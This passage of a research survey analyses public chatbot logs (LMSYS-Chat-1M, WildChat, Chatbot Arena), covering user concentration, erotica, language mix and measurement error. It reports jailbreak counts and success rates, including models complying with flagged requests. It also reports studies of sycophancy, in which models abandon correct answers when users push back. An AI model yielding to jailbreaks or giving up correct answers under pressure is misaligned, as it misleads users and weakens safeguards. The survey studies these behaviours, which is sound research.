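Zheng and colleagues give an example of a good test question. A user has 4,000 apples and 2,500 oranges, plans to buy 4,500 more pieces of fruit, and wants to end up with equal numbers of each. GPT-4 correctly answered that the user should buy 1,500 apples and 3,000 oranges, while GPT-3.5 got it wrong. The user was probably testing the models rather than planning a real purchase. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the dataset could contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard benchmarks, so other visitors may have copied their questions from published tests.

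People who ask questions to test a model often know the answer already, so they can spot a mistake more easily than someone who doesn't. They also have less reason to correct it, because they have learned what they wanted to learn. Some testers dispute a correct answer to see whether the model gives in, which looks exactly like a sincere user's mistake in the text. A log with many such tests would contain more pushback against correct answers than ordinary use does, but none of these studies counts them.

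Users who know they are there to judge can still miss errors. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles while checking the answers against outside sources. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

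Battles also leave few written corrections because a dissatisfied visitor can click "both are bad" instead. Conversations in the 33,000-battle release averaged 1.2 turns (a turn is a user message and a reply), compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so they averaged 0.2 turns after the first, compared with 1.0. If that release is typical and battles made up 19% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, they supplied only about 4% of its follow-up turns. A study of corrections in the dataset is therefore almost entirely about people using the other two interfaces, although a study of opening messages includes a fair number of battles.

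### Are LMSYS prompts worse than WildChat's?

Liu and colleagues argue that WildChat reflects real needs more closely, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. They scored prompts from both datasets on seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. For each dataset, they compared 1,000 random prompts with 1,000 that drew negative feedback and 1,000 that drew positive feedback.

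| Average score over the seven criteria | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Prompts followed by negative feedback | 0.231 | 0.317 |
| Prompts followed by positive feedback | 0.181 | 0.331 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that WildChat's prompts are generally better, but the scores for the random prompts differ by only 0.003, well within sampling error. LMSYS prompts score slightly higher on real-world application (0.888 against 0.844) and specificity (0.312 against 0.242). If most LMSYS visitors had been sending contrived tests, their prompts would be more likely to score lower on both. But the scoring may not detect contrived prompts like the fruit problem, which is specific and sounds practical.

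The datasets differ clearly only where users reacted to the reply. On LMSYS, complaints tended to follow weaker prompts than average, so some may reflect a vague request more than a bad answer. Praise followed even weaker prompts, and in a selection that Liu and colleagues read, many users were encouraging a model that had gone along with a jailbreak. In WildChat, complaints followed prompts of ordinary quality.

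GPT-4o-mini's feedback labels, which define these groups, are unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested it on fully hand-labelled conversations, only 30% of the turns it marked as negative feedback were actually negative feedback. The low scores in the LMSYS negative group could therefore partly reflect the kinds of conversation that GPT-4o-mini tends to mislabel.

### Did the Arena's users change?

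Arena data from after LMSYS-Chat-1M ended cover only battles, so they show what happened to the evaluators but not whether the site's other visitors changed.

| | Arena release, April to June 2023 | LMSYS-Chat-1M, April to August 2023 | Arena data, April 2023 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 33,000 | 1,000,000 | 243,329 |
| Users, as counted by the team | 13,383 | 210,479 | 90,051 |
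| Average turns | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Average tokens per prompt | 52.3 | 69.5 | 94.9 |

Prompts became much longer, but battles stayed short. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topics in the data up to January 2024, and the largest accounted for only about 1% of prompts. This is hard to compare with the 20 groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the number of groups depends heavily on the method, and Zheng and colleagues had fixed theirs at 20 in advance. Coding's share is somewhat easier to compare, although the two teams that measured it defined coding differently. It was 19% of 1.5 million votes in Chiang and colleagues' conference slides for *Chatbot Arena*, close to the 18% that Schneider and colleagues found in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

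Voters became harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, and persisted when they accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty.

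The rise was nearly as steep without the most active 1% of voters, who cast 22% of these votes, so heavy users don't explain it. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who arrived in 2023, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore probably had lower standards than later users. If the same models gave the same answers today, more users would probably be dissatisfied. But clicking "both are bad" takes less effort than writing a complaint, so clicks and complaints may not have risen at the same rate.

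## How much of the data is fiction, erotica and jailbreaking, and how few people wrote it?

About a third of WildChat's English conversations ask for fiction, and roughly 200 people probably wrote more than four-fifths of those, so any rate calculated over the whole dataset depends heavily on them. Sexual content is common in both datasets, and in WildChat most of it is fiction. Jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model produce content it is trained to refuse, are much rarer, but researchers often count them together with erotica.

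### How much of WildChat is fiction?

For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Neel Gupta, Maria Antoniak and Melanie Walsh classified the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release. They first set aside conversations with words that suggest other tasks, such as "python" or "cover letter". They then used a small OpenAI model to classify the remaining conversations, based on the first three exchanges of each, by whether the user had asked for fiction, fan fiction (stories that borrow characters or settings from existing works) or sexually explicit material. Their broad definition of fiction includes role play, scripts and "what if" questions about existing characters.

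The three researchers also read 300 random conversations and compared the model's labels with their own consensus. They agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for fiction and 0.80 for explicit material).

| | Conversations | Share of English conversations | Labels that were correct | Real cases the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 34% | 97% | 94% |
| Fan fiction | 95,450 | 17% | 94% | 85% |
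| Sexually explicit | 57,724 | 10% | 84% | 69% |

The model missed more explicit conversations than it wrongly included. If the same error rates hold for the whole set, the true shares are about 35% for fiction and 12% for explicit material. The 12% figure is rough because a sample of 300 contains only a few dozen explicit conversations.

Gupta and colleagues also searched users' prompts for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", and found 200,334 conversations (35%), almost the same total. But the two methods overlapped by only about half, so the similar totals are weaker confirmation than they seem. The search picked up requests for computer scripts and missed stories that people asked for in other words, so the hand-labelled sample is much better evidence.

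### The people behind the fiction

The fiction came from 12,947 hashed IP addresses. Gupta and colleagues treated two addresses as one user if they were in the same state and had sent nearly identical prompts, to partly correct for people whose addresses changed. That left an estimated 10,082 users. The method counts strangers in the same state as one user if they paste the same popular template, and it still counts a person more than once if they write something different from each address.

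About 200 people, or 2% of these users, wrote more than 80% of the fiction conversations, averaging over 770 each. The other 9,900 or so averaged fewer than four, and more than half of all the estimated users asked for fiction only once.

The most prolific user started the same story thousands of times over several months. It is set in the world of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game, and in most versions a character called Natsuki unexpectedly goes into labour. The user's message often breaks off in the middle of a line of dialogue so that the model will finish it. Gupta and colleagues call people like this "infinite story demanders". They use "story cyclers" for people who repeat one story for a while and then switch to another. One story cycler had more than 900 conversations over eleven months, which included time-travel plots and fake news articles. Over 200 of the conversations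 featured the actor Matthew Broderick.

To measure the repetition, they grouped near-identical opening prompts and calculated

**repetition rate = 1 − (number of distinct groups ÷ number of conversations)**

A user whose 20 conversations fall into five groups has a rate of 75%. The average was 42% among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the most active 2% of those users, and 85% among the ten most prolific. The formula itself causes part of this rise, since a user with two conversations can't score above 50%, while one with a thousand can reach 99.9%. Still, at a rate of 85%, 1,000 conversations contain only 150 distinct openings.

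Some of the repetition may reflect dissatisfaction. The Natsuki user often restarted with the same prompt, then eventually added part of one of the model's replies to it. Gupta and colleagues think the user had finally got a version they liked, but can't be sure without asking. If so, this user rejected replies by opening a new conversation rather than by complaining. A study that looks for negative feedback in follow-up turns would count the abandoned attempts as conversations without dissatisfaction.

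### What concentration does to an estimate

Suppose 100 users have 1,000 conversations between them. Two users have 400 each, and the other 98 share the remaining 200, or about two each. The effective number of users is the number of equally active users who would give an equally precise estimate:

**effective number = (Σ nᵢ)² ÷ Σ nᵢ²**

where nᵢ is the number of conversations that user i has. If all 100 users had ten conversations each, the result would be 1,000² ÷ (100 × 10²) = 100. With two heavy users, it is 1,000² ÷ (2 × 400² + 98 × 2.04²), which is about 3.

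The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose users correct the model at different rates, and these rates have variance σ² across users. An average over conversations gives user i, who has nᵢ conversations, a weight of nᵢ ÷ Σnᵢ, so its variance is σ² × Σnᵢ² ÷ (Σnᵢ)², which equals σ² divided by the effective number of users. This leaves out chance variation among each person's conversations, which is the only part of the error that collecting more conversations from the same two people reduces.

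Concentration can also change the estimate itself. Suppose the two heavy users always ask for fiction and everyone else does so in 5% of conversations. Fiction then makes up 81% of the conversations, but only about 7% if each user counts equally. Without those two users, both figures would be 5%.

WildChat's fiction is less extreme than this example, but still highly concentrated. If the 200 or so heavy writers were all equally active, the effective number would be about 315, compared with 10,082 estimated users. The actual effective number is lower because some of them wrote far more than others. Characters from *Doki Doki Literature Club!* appear in 22,381 conversations, or 11.5% of the fiction and nearly 4% of all English conversations. The next most common fictional world accounts for 2.6% of the fiction. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, *Doki Doki Literature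 Club!* fell sharply in the ranking of fictional worlds, and better-known ones such as Pokémon and Game of Thrones rose. If one person wrote all 22,381 conversations, the effective number would be at most about 65.

The problem is worse for rare behaviours, because one person can supply a large share of the cases. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) studied when models would choose to leave a conversation, using WildChat and another collection of ChatGPT logs. Among the conversations that models left, 728 were about fish killed by flatulence. The researchers concluded that these probably came from a single user and didn't treat them as a general category. The same number of conversations from one user would have been harder to spot if the topic had been less unusual.

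### What happens when each person counts once?

Keeping one conversation per estimated user cuts the fiction share from 34% to 7.1%. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with different labels. Story generation was the most common task in a random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations. In a sample of 5,000 limited to one conversation per IP address, it ranked behind explanations, looking up information, writing code and editing text. The paper attributes the difference to specific power users. But the larger sample also excluded conversations with duplicate openings, which would have removed some repeated stories even without the limit per address.

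The Washington Post used a looser limit in 2024. It took nearly 200,000 English conversations and kept only each user's first prompt of the day, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*. That left nearly 40,000 prompts. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that the Post's journalists categorised a random sample of 458 and found that 21% were creative writing or role play, 18% homework help and 7% coding. With a sample that small, the 21% could easily be off by four points. A daily limit also leaves heavy users with a lot of influence, because someone who visits every day for a year contributes 365 prompts.

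| | What they counted | How they limited heavy users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Fiction | No limit | 34% |
| Washington Post, reported by Willison | Creative writing and role play | First prompt per user per day | 21% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, low-activity users | Creative writing and editing | Dropped addresses with over 161 conversations | 21.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fiction | One conversation per estimated user | 7.1% |

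Hicke and Tomlinson's result is hard to reconcile with the 7.1%, because their limit should have removed most of the heaviest fiction writers. Creative writing was also less common among their high-activity users, at 14.9%, when one would expect it to be more common if heavy users wrote most of the fiction.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Hicke and Tomlinson's category covers more than fiction, and their data covers every language and runs a few months later. Changing addresses could matter just as much, because a heavy writer whose address changes can stay below the limit. Gupta and colleagues merged some of these addresses, but Hicke and Tomlinson did not. Both teams have released their labels, and the releases share hundreds of thousands of conversations. Other researchers could compare the labels on those conversations to see how much of the gap comes from definitions.

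Until someone does that, the better figure depends on the purpose. The 34% describes the text in the log, so it suits rates calculated over all English conversations. The 7.1% comes closer to describing visitors, although it gives a person who typed "Hi" and left as much weight as someone who used the chatbot every day.

### Sexual and other flagged content

In WildChat, 10.46% of user turns were flagged by at least one of two automatic classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool. Of the turns that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual.

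Zheng and colleagues used only OpenAI's moderation tool on LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4% of the dataset. Of those, 33,968 (62%) were flagged for sexual content and 21,167 for harassment, the next most common category. Some conversations fell into several categories.

WildChat's toxicity figure is a share of user turns and uses two classifiers, while the LMSYS figure is a share of conversations and uses one, so the figures don't show that WildChat has twice as much toxic content. Sexual content does seem more dominant in WildChat, although the different units make that comparison rough too.

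The two classifiers flagged 94,870 of WildChat's English conversations, and Gupta and colleagues had labelled 71% of these as fiction. The classifiers flagged 35% of fiction conversations but only 7% of the rest. Of the sexually explicit conversations, 90% were also labelled as fiction.

OpenAI's tool misses a lot of toxic content, so the true totals are probably higher. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,166 opening messages that people sent in spring 2023 to the Vicuna demo, the service that LMSYS-Chat-1M also came from (LMSYS, 2023). Four researchers labelled the messages by hand, except those that another moderation tool had scored as very unlikely to be toxic. In the test portion, OpenAI's tool was right about 84% of the messages it flagged but caught only 11.7% of the toxic ones. That catch rate can't be used to scale up the number of toxic conversations found in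 LMSYS-Chat-1M, because it was measured on single messages, and a long erotic conversation gives the tool many chances to flag something.

The later WildChat release has an even larger share of flagged conversations. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, the publishers used the same two classifiers to remove about a third of the conversations from the public version. In the first release, the classifiers flagged 17% of English conversations. Language and the automated traffic that arrived after September 2024 could each account for some of the increase. The public version lacks much of WildChat's erotica. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, researchers have to apply for access to the full version.

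Without a figure from a commercial chatbot, it is also hard to tell how unusual WildChat's amount of erotica is. VICE reports that 7% of conversations in the Post's analysis sought sexual content. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, and suspect the companies included it in broader categories.

### Why did one LMSYS model attract so much of it?

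In LMSYS-Chat-1M, flagged messages are concentrated in conversations with one model. Zheng and colleagues published counts for seven of the 25:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
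| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |

Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but at least 13% of the flagged ones. Most of its flagged conversations were sexual. The moderation tool flagged the model's replies in 6,721 conversations and classed 6,279 conversations as sexual.

Vicuna-33B and Vicuna-13B are different sizes of the same model, and neither had safety training, so a greater willingness to comply is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Users may have heard that the larger version wrote better erotica. The gap may also come from very few people. At Vicuna-13B's rate, Vicuna-33B would have had about 1,000 conversations with flagged user messages, 6,000 fewer than it did. Eight people as active as the average heavy fiction writer in WildChat could have produced the difference. The LMSYS release has no user identifiers,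 so outsiders can't check how many people were involved.

Flagged requests are a problem for anyone comparing models within LMSYS-Chat-1M. If users behave differently with Vicuna-33B than with Vicuna-13B, the reason could be that nearly a quarter of Vicuna-33B's conversations contain them.

### Jailbreak testers and erotica writers

Some people write jailbreak prompts to find out whether they can beat a model's safeguards, and others use them to get an erotic story the model won't otherwise write. Both groups may send exactly the same message, but someone who wants the story cares whether it is good and may ask for changes, while a tester may lose interest as soon as the model complies or refuses.

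The largest published counts don't separate jailbreaking from fiction and erotica. Zheng and colleagues count every conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak "attempt" and every one with a flagged reply as a "success". Vicuna-13B had 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes, while Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, had 831 attempts and 53 successes. But people could usually get erotica from Vicuna just by asking, so many of its "jailbreaks" probably involved no trick.

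*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) applied a similar definition to 2.2 million conversations, about 90% of which came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks, in which both the user and the model wrote toxic text, and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, in which only the user did, for a total of 5% of the conversations. The paper ignored users' intent because it is hard to measure. An insult that the model answered politely can therefore count as a failed jailbreak, and an erotic story that the model wrote on request can count as a successful one.

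This definition also weakens their main conclusion. They compared the jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was, and found almost no difference. They take this as a sign that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. A simpler explanation is that most of these conversations weren't engineered attacks, so they didn't need to be more complex than other requests.

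WildChat's creators searched the dataset for jailbreak prompts that people share online. The seven most common appear about 9,800 times, equivalent to just under 1% of the conversations, and came from at most about 1,300 IP addresses, or 0.6% of the total. The address count is a maximum because someone who used several of the prompts is counted once for each. The jailbreak count is an underestimate because the search misses prompts that users wrote themselves.

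Lin and colleagues looked for jailbreaks by hand, so they could include original ones. They found jailbreaks in 1.75% of opening messages to the Vicuna demo and toxicity of any kind in 7.10%, so only about a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaks. Their sample covers two weeks soon after the demo opened, when more visitors than usual may have been testing what it would do.

Jailbreak prompts probably appear in about 1% to 2% of conversations in both datasets, and testers wrote only some of them. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that erotic content was frequent in WildChat's jailbreak, role-play and story conversations, and that the same users often asked for it repeatedly. They also suggest that people may have used WildChat for prohibited requests to avoid a ban from OpenAI. Avoiding a ban would matter more to someone who regularly wanted erotica than to someone running a quick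 test.

How often people used the shared prompts fits this too. Each address used them at least 7.5 times on average, and a tester would rarely need to try the same prompt that often, but a few very heavy users could have raised the average. Researchers could check by following each address in WildChat after the model complied, to see whether the user continued the story or moved on.

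## Why are Russian and Chinese users so prominent, and what does language do to the measurements?

About 30% of WildChat's IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Free access to OpenAI's models is the most likely reason so many people there used WildChat's chatbot, although nobody asked them why they did. Their presence affects estimates of both sycophancy and user correction, because a model can be more sycophantic in one language than in another, and the tools that detect corrections may miss more of them outside English.

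### Where the users were

The first two columns below come from *WildChat*. The third divides the number of addresses by rough population figures.

| Location | Share of addresses | Addresses per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | 13 |
| Russia | 15.6% | 22 |
| Mainland China | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| Hong Kong | 4.6% | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | 11 |
| Germany | 3.6% | 9 |
| France | 3.4% | 10 |

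Hong Kong had almost ten times as many IP addresses per resident as the United States, and Russia had about 1.7 times as many. Mainland China had far fewer per resident, so its users are prominent mainly because its population is so large.

English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English accounts for 78%, Russian for 2.8% and Chinese for 2.5%. Zheng and colleagues list that dataset's five most common languages, in order, as English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

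### Did they come because OpenAI didn't serve them?

In early April 2023, days before the earliest conversations in WildChat's first release, Business Today's *Not just Italy, ChatGPT is unavailable in these countries as well* reported that Hong Kong was missing from OpenAI's list of supported places. During Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that spring, Digital Trends named Russia and China among the countries OpenAI itself had blocked. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reports that OpenAI's list excluded mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and that OpenAI planned extra steps to block access.

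WildChat offered a way round these restrictions. The site sent visitors' messages to OpenAI from its own server, so visitors weren't blocked because of their location. It also offered free access to GPT-4, which people in these places might have struggled to buy even with a VPN (a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company now blocks customers who use payment methods from unsupported countries. It may have done so then too.

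Like WildChat, the LMSYS site was free and required no account, but it attracted relatively few Russian and Chinese speakers. This may be because WildChat offered OpenAI's models directly, while the LMSYS site gave visitors Vicuna by default. If so, people in blocked countries were looking specifically for ChatGPT rather than any free chatbot.

Restricted access can't explain every popular language. Portuguese came second on the LMSYS site even though OpenAI served both Brazil and Portugal. Word of mouth may also matter. The WildChat paper notes that people shared links to its chatbot on several Reddit forums, and a popular post on a Russian or Chinese forum could have brought in thousands of visitors.

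Researchers could test this explanation using WildChat's time and country data for Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable when WildChat opened but returned within weeks. If people came to WildChat because they couldn't use ChatGPT, Italy's share of visitors should have fallen when ChatGPT came back.

VPNs also make the locations less reliable. In *My country is appearing in the list of supported countries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user in China describes trying to reach ChatGPT through a Hong Kong VPN. Some of WildChat's Hong Kong addresses may therefore belong to people on the mainland, and other mainland users may appear to be in the United States or Japan. The true share from mainland China is probably higher than 10%.

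ChatGPT was not officially available in the places that supplied 30% of WildChat's IP addresses. Some people there used it anyway, but even OpenAI's records would tend to list them under whichever country their VPN used.

### How reliable are the language labels?

Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while WildChat's creators counted 65 in the same dataset. The two teams used different detectors, and WildChat's creators included only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. That threshold is still low for a dataset with about two million user messages, because a detector that mistook one message in 20,000 for Latin would be enough to add Latin to the list.

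The shares of the main languages also differ between papers, but by less. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) reports that WildChat is 15.9% Chinese and 10.5% Russian, while the original paper reports 13.4% and 11.6%. Some of the difference could come from using a different version of the dataset or counting conversations instead of turns. WildChat's users often switch languages, so a conversation labeled with one language may contain messages in two.

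Data for less common languages can be badly misleading. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, found Chinese text in conversations labelled as Japanese. More than half of the roughly 15,000 conversations labelled as German began with the same request for ten keywords, so comparing German and English speakers in WildChat would largely mean comparing one template with a varied group of people.

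### Are models more sycophantic in some languages?

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested three models in six languages. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After a model answered, they challenged it in the same language, for example by writing "That is incorrect" or "Most people disagree with that answer." They used four kinds of challenge and never suggested a particular wrong answer.

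The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

| Model and test | English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 51% | 53% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68% | 73% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 63% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU | 25% | 22% | 27% |

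When challenged, Qwen gave way two to three times as often in English as in Chinese, even though it answered more accurately in English. Llama gave way most often in Russian, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no consistent pattern. The published margins of error, about four to six points for GPT-5.4 mini and for Qwen on MMLU, were calculated as if the four challenges to each question were independent. If a model that gives way to one challenge tends to give way to the others, the true margins could be up to twice as wide. Qwen's gap between English and Chinese is too large for wider margins to matter, but GPT-5.4 mini's differences could be due to chance.

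These rates show how much a dataset's languages could affect an estimate. If users pushed back equally often in English, Russian and Chinese, and the TruthfulQA rates held, Qwen would abandon 53% of its correct answers with WildChat's mix of those languages and 62% with the LMSYS mix. The same change in mix would raise GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 23% to 25% and leave Llama's at 51%, so a single correction for language wouldn't work for every model.

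Researchers also need to check whether the first answer was right. Llama answered 56% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in English but only 40% in Chinese, so more of its changed answers in Chinese would have been wrong to begin with. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of the changes from a wrong answer led to the right one. Counting every change as sycophancy would make a model look more sycophantic in languages where it is less accurate.

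How often models agree with opinions also varies by language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three models on 353 opinions taken from tweets. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 11% in English and 43% in Chinese, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 3% and 8%. GPT-4o mini agreed with 18% in both languages, but with 45% in Arabic. The study didn't include Russian. The prompts also attributed each opinion to a friend of the user and asked for the model's stance. Agreeing with the friend isn't necessarily sycophantic, especially if the opinion is reasonable.

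The largest experiment suggests that sycophancy is worst in languages with little training data. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that didn't, then calculated the average log-probability the model assigned to each reply's tokens. They counted the model as sycophantic when the agreeing reply scored higher. Mistral 7B's rate was 28% in languages with plenty of training data and 53% in languages with less, such as Hindi and Persian, but Gemma 3 12B's barely changed, from 26% to 27%.

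English, Russian and Chinese all belong to the first group, so these results mainly concern WildChat's smaller languages. The method could also exaggerate the gap, because a clumsy translation of the disagreeing reply would make that reply less probable, and the model would look more sycophantic. Bilingual volunteers checked whether the translations kept their meaning, but an accurate translation can still sound unnatural.

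Even a single language may be too broad a category, since *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* found significant differences between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese. None of these four studies tested GPT-3.5, which answered 76% of WildChat's conversations. The studies show that language can change a model's sycophancy, but not whether WildChat's mix of languages raised or lowered its overall rate of sycophancy.

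### Do judges miss corrections in Russian and Chinese?

LLM judges seem somewhat less accurate in Chinese than in English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four models 419 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair followed the user's instruction better, then repeated the test with everything translated into Chinese.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
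|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

The changed verdicts are weaker evidence than the lower accuracy, because these judges are unstable even without translation. Swapping the order of the two replies changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts in English, nearly as many as translation did. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the translations, which GPT-4.1 mini produced.

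Choosing the better reply is a different task from spotting a correction. A judge might easily recognise "That's wrong" in any language but miss a polite hint such as "Could you check the date again?" Measuring this would require Russian and Chinese speakers to label follow-up turns by hand, and researchers to report the judge's accuracy for each language. An overall figure, such as the kappa of 0.50 for dissatisfaction in *WildFeedback* (2024), can be much higher than the figure for a particular language.

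Some dissatisfaction barely shows in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One dissatisfied user had written only "SHORTER". GPT-5.1 tried to identify the dissatisfying replies from the user's next message and scored 26% on a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases, where random guessing would score 18%.

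Keyword rules have more obvious problems. A list of English words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" matches almost nothing in Russian or Chinese, and translating the list creates new errors. In Chinese, 不对 means "not right", but it also appears in 对不对 ("is that right?"), so a rule can count a question as a correction. In Russian, a search for верно ("correct") also matches неверно ("incorrect"), so a rule can count a correction as praise.

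If the judge misses more corrections in one language than in another, users can seem to differ when they don't. Suppose users correct the model in 5% of follow-up turns in both English and Russian. If the judge detects 80% of the English corrections and 50% of the Russian ones, the measured rates will be 4% and 2.5%, and Russian speakers will seem more deferential.

Russian-speaking users may have had more errors to correct. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) asked ChatGPT whether political statements were true, false or somewhere in between. ChatGPT judged 79% correctly in English and 70% in Russian, so it failed about 1.4 times as often in Russian. If users noticed and mentioned errors equally often in both languages, the true correction rate on such questions would be higher in Russian, but a judge that is poor at detecting corrections could hide the difference.

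### What does an English-only filter remove?

Many researchers avoid these problems by keeping only English conversations, which removes about 47% of WildChat's turns and 22% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's. Murayama and colleagues' classification of about half a million WildChat conversations suggests that this also changes the mix of uses in the data. "Search" means using the chatbot in place of a search engine, and "support" means getting help with a task. The last column combines their counts for all the languages they studied.

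| Use | English | Russian | Chinese | All 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 29% | 49% | 43% | 35% |
| Support | 50% | 31% | 36% | 44% |
| Dialogue | 7.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

Keeping only English data lowers the share of searches and raises the share of dialogue by more than a third. The classifier may be less accurate in some languages than in others, so small differences mean little. But Ma and colleagues found a similarly large gap in work-related use between China and the United States, although scripts may account for part of it.

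The filter may also remove some of WildChat's more ordinary users. People in Russia and China couldn't easily get ChatGPT, so they had a reason to use the site for everyday questions. Most English speakers could get ChatGPT, so those who chose WildChat were more likely to want something else, such as anonymity, free GPT-4 or fewer limits on erotica. Russian speakers' use of WildChat resembles their use of ChatGPT elsewhere. Search made up 49% of their WildChat conversations, 50% of the ChatGPT screenshots that Murayama and colleagues collected from Russian-language Twitter, and 45% of those from the Russian social network VK. This comparison is rough because people choose which screenshots to share.

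Much of what researchers know about WildChat's users describes only the English half of the dataset. For instance, fiction makes up 34% of the English conversations. If there were no fiction in any other language, fiction would make up about 19% of the whole dataset. The WildChat paper also used only English conversations for the sample in which it classed 61.9% as creative writing or help with writing and similar tasks.

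Filtering by language is also a poor way to select people from English-speaking countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 27% of WildChat's IP addresses, about half of English's share of the turns. People elsewhere must therefore have written some of the English, unless users in those three countries wrote far more than everyone else. Someone in Moscow who wrote half their messages in English would stay in the data, but without the other half of their messages. Researchers who want to exclude people without official access to ChatGPT can filter WildChat by country instead, although this will miss some VPN users. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no country field, so language is the only filter available.

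## Which models answered these users, and how sycophantic were they compared with today's?

GPT-3.5 wrote most of WildChat's replies, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote about half of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. On one large test of factual questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 adopted users' false claims far more often than recent models did. On other tests the gap was smaller or reversed, so researchers can't use a fixed multiplier to convert a rate from these logs into a rate for today's chatbots.

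### What the two sites served

In WildChat's first release, about 76% of conversations were with versions of GPT-3.5 and 24% with versions of GPT-4. The GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023, so almost all WildChat conversations from those months are with GPT-3.5. WildChat-4.8M also includes newer models such as GPT-4o, so the two releases can show different rates of sycophancy even for similar users.

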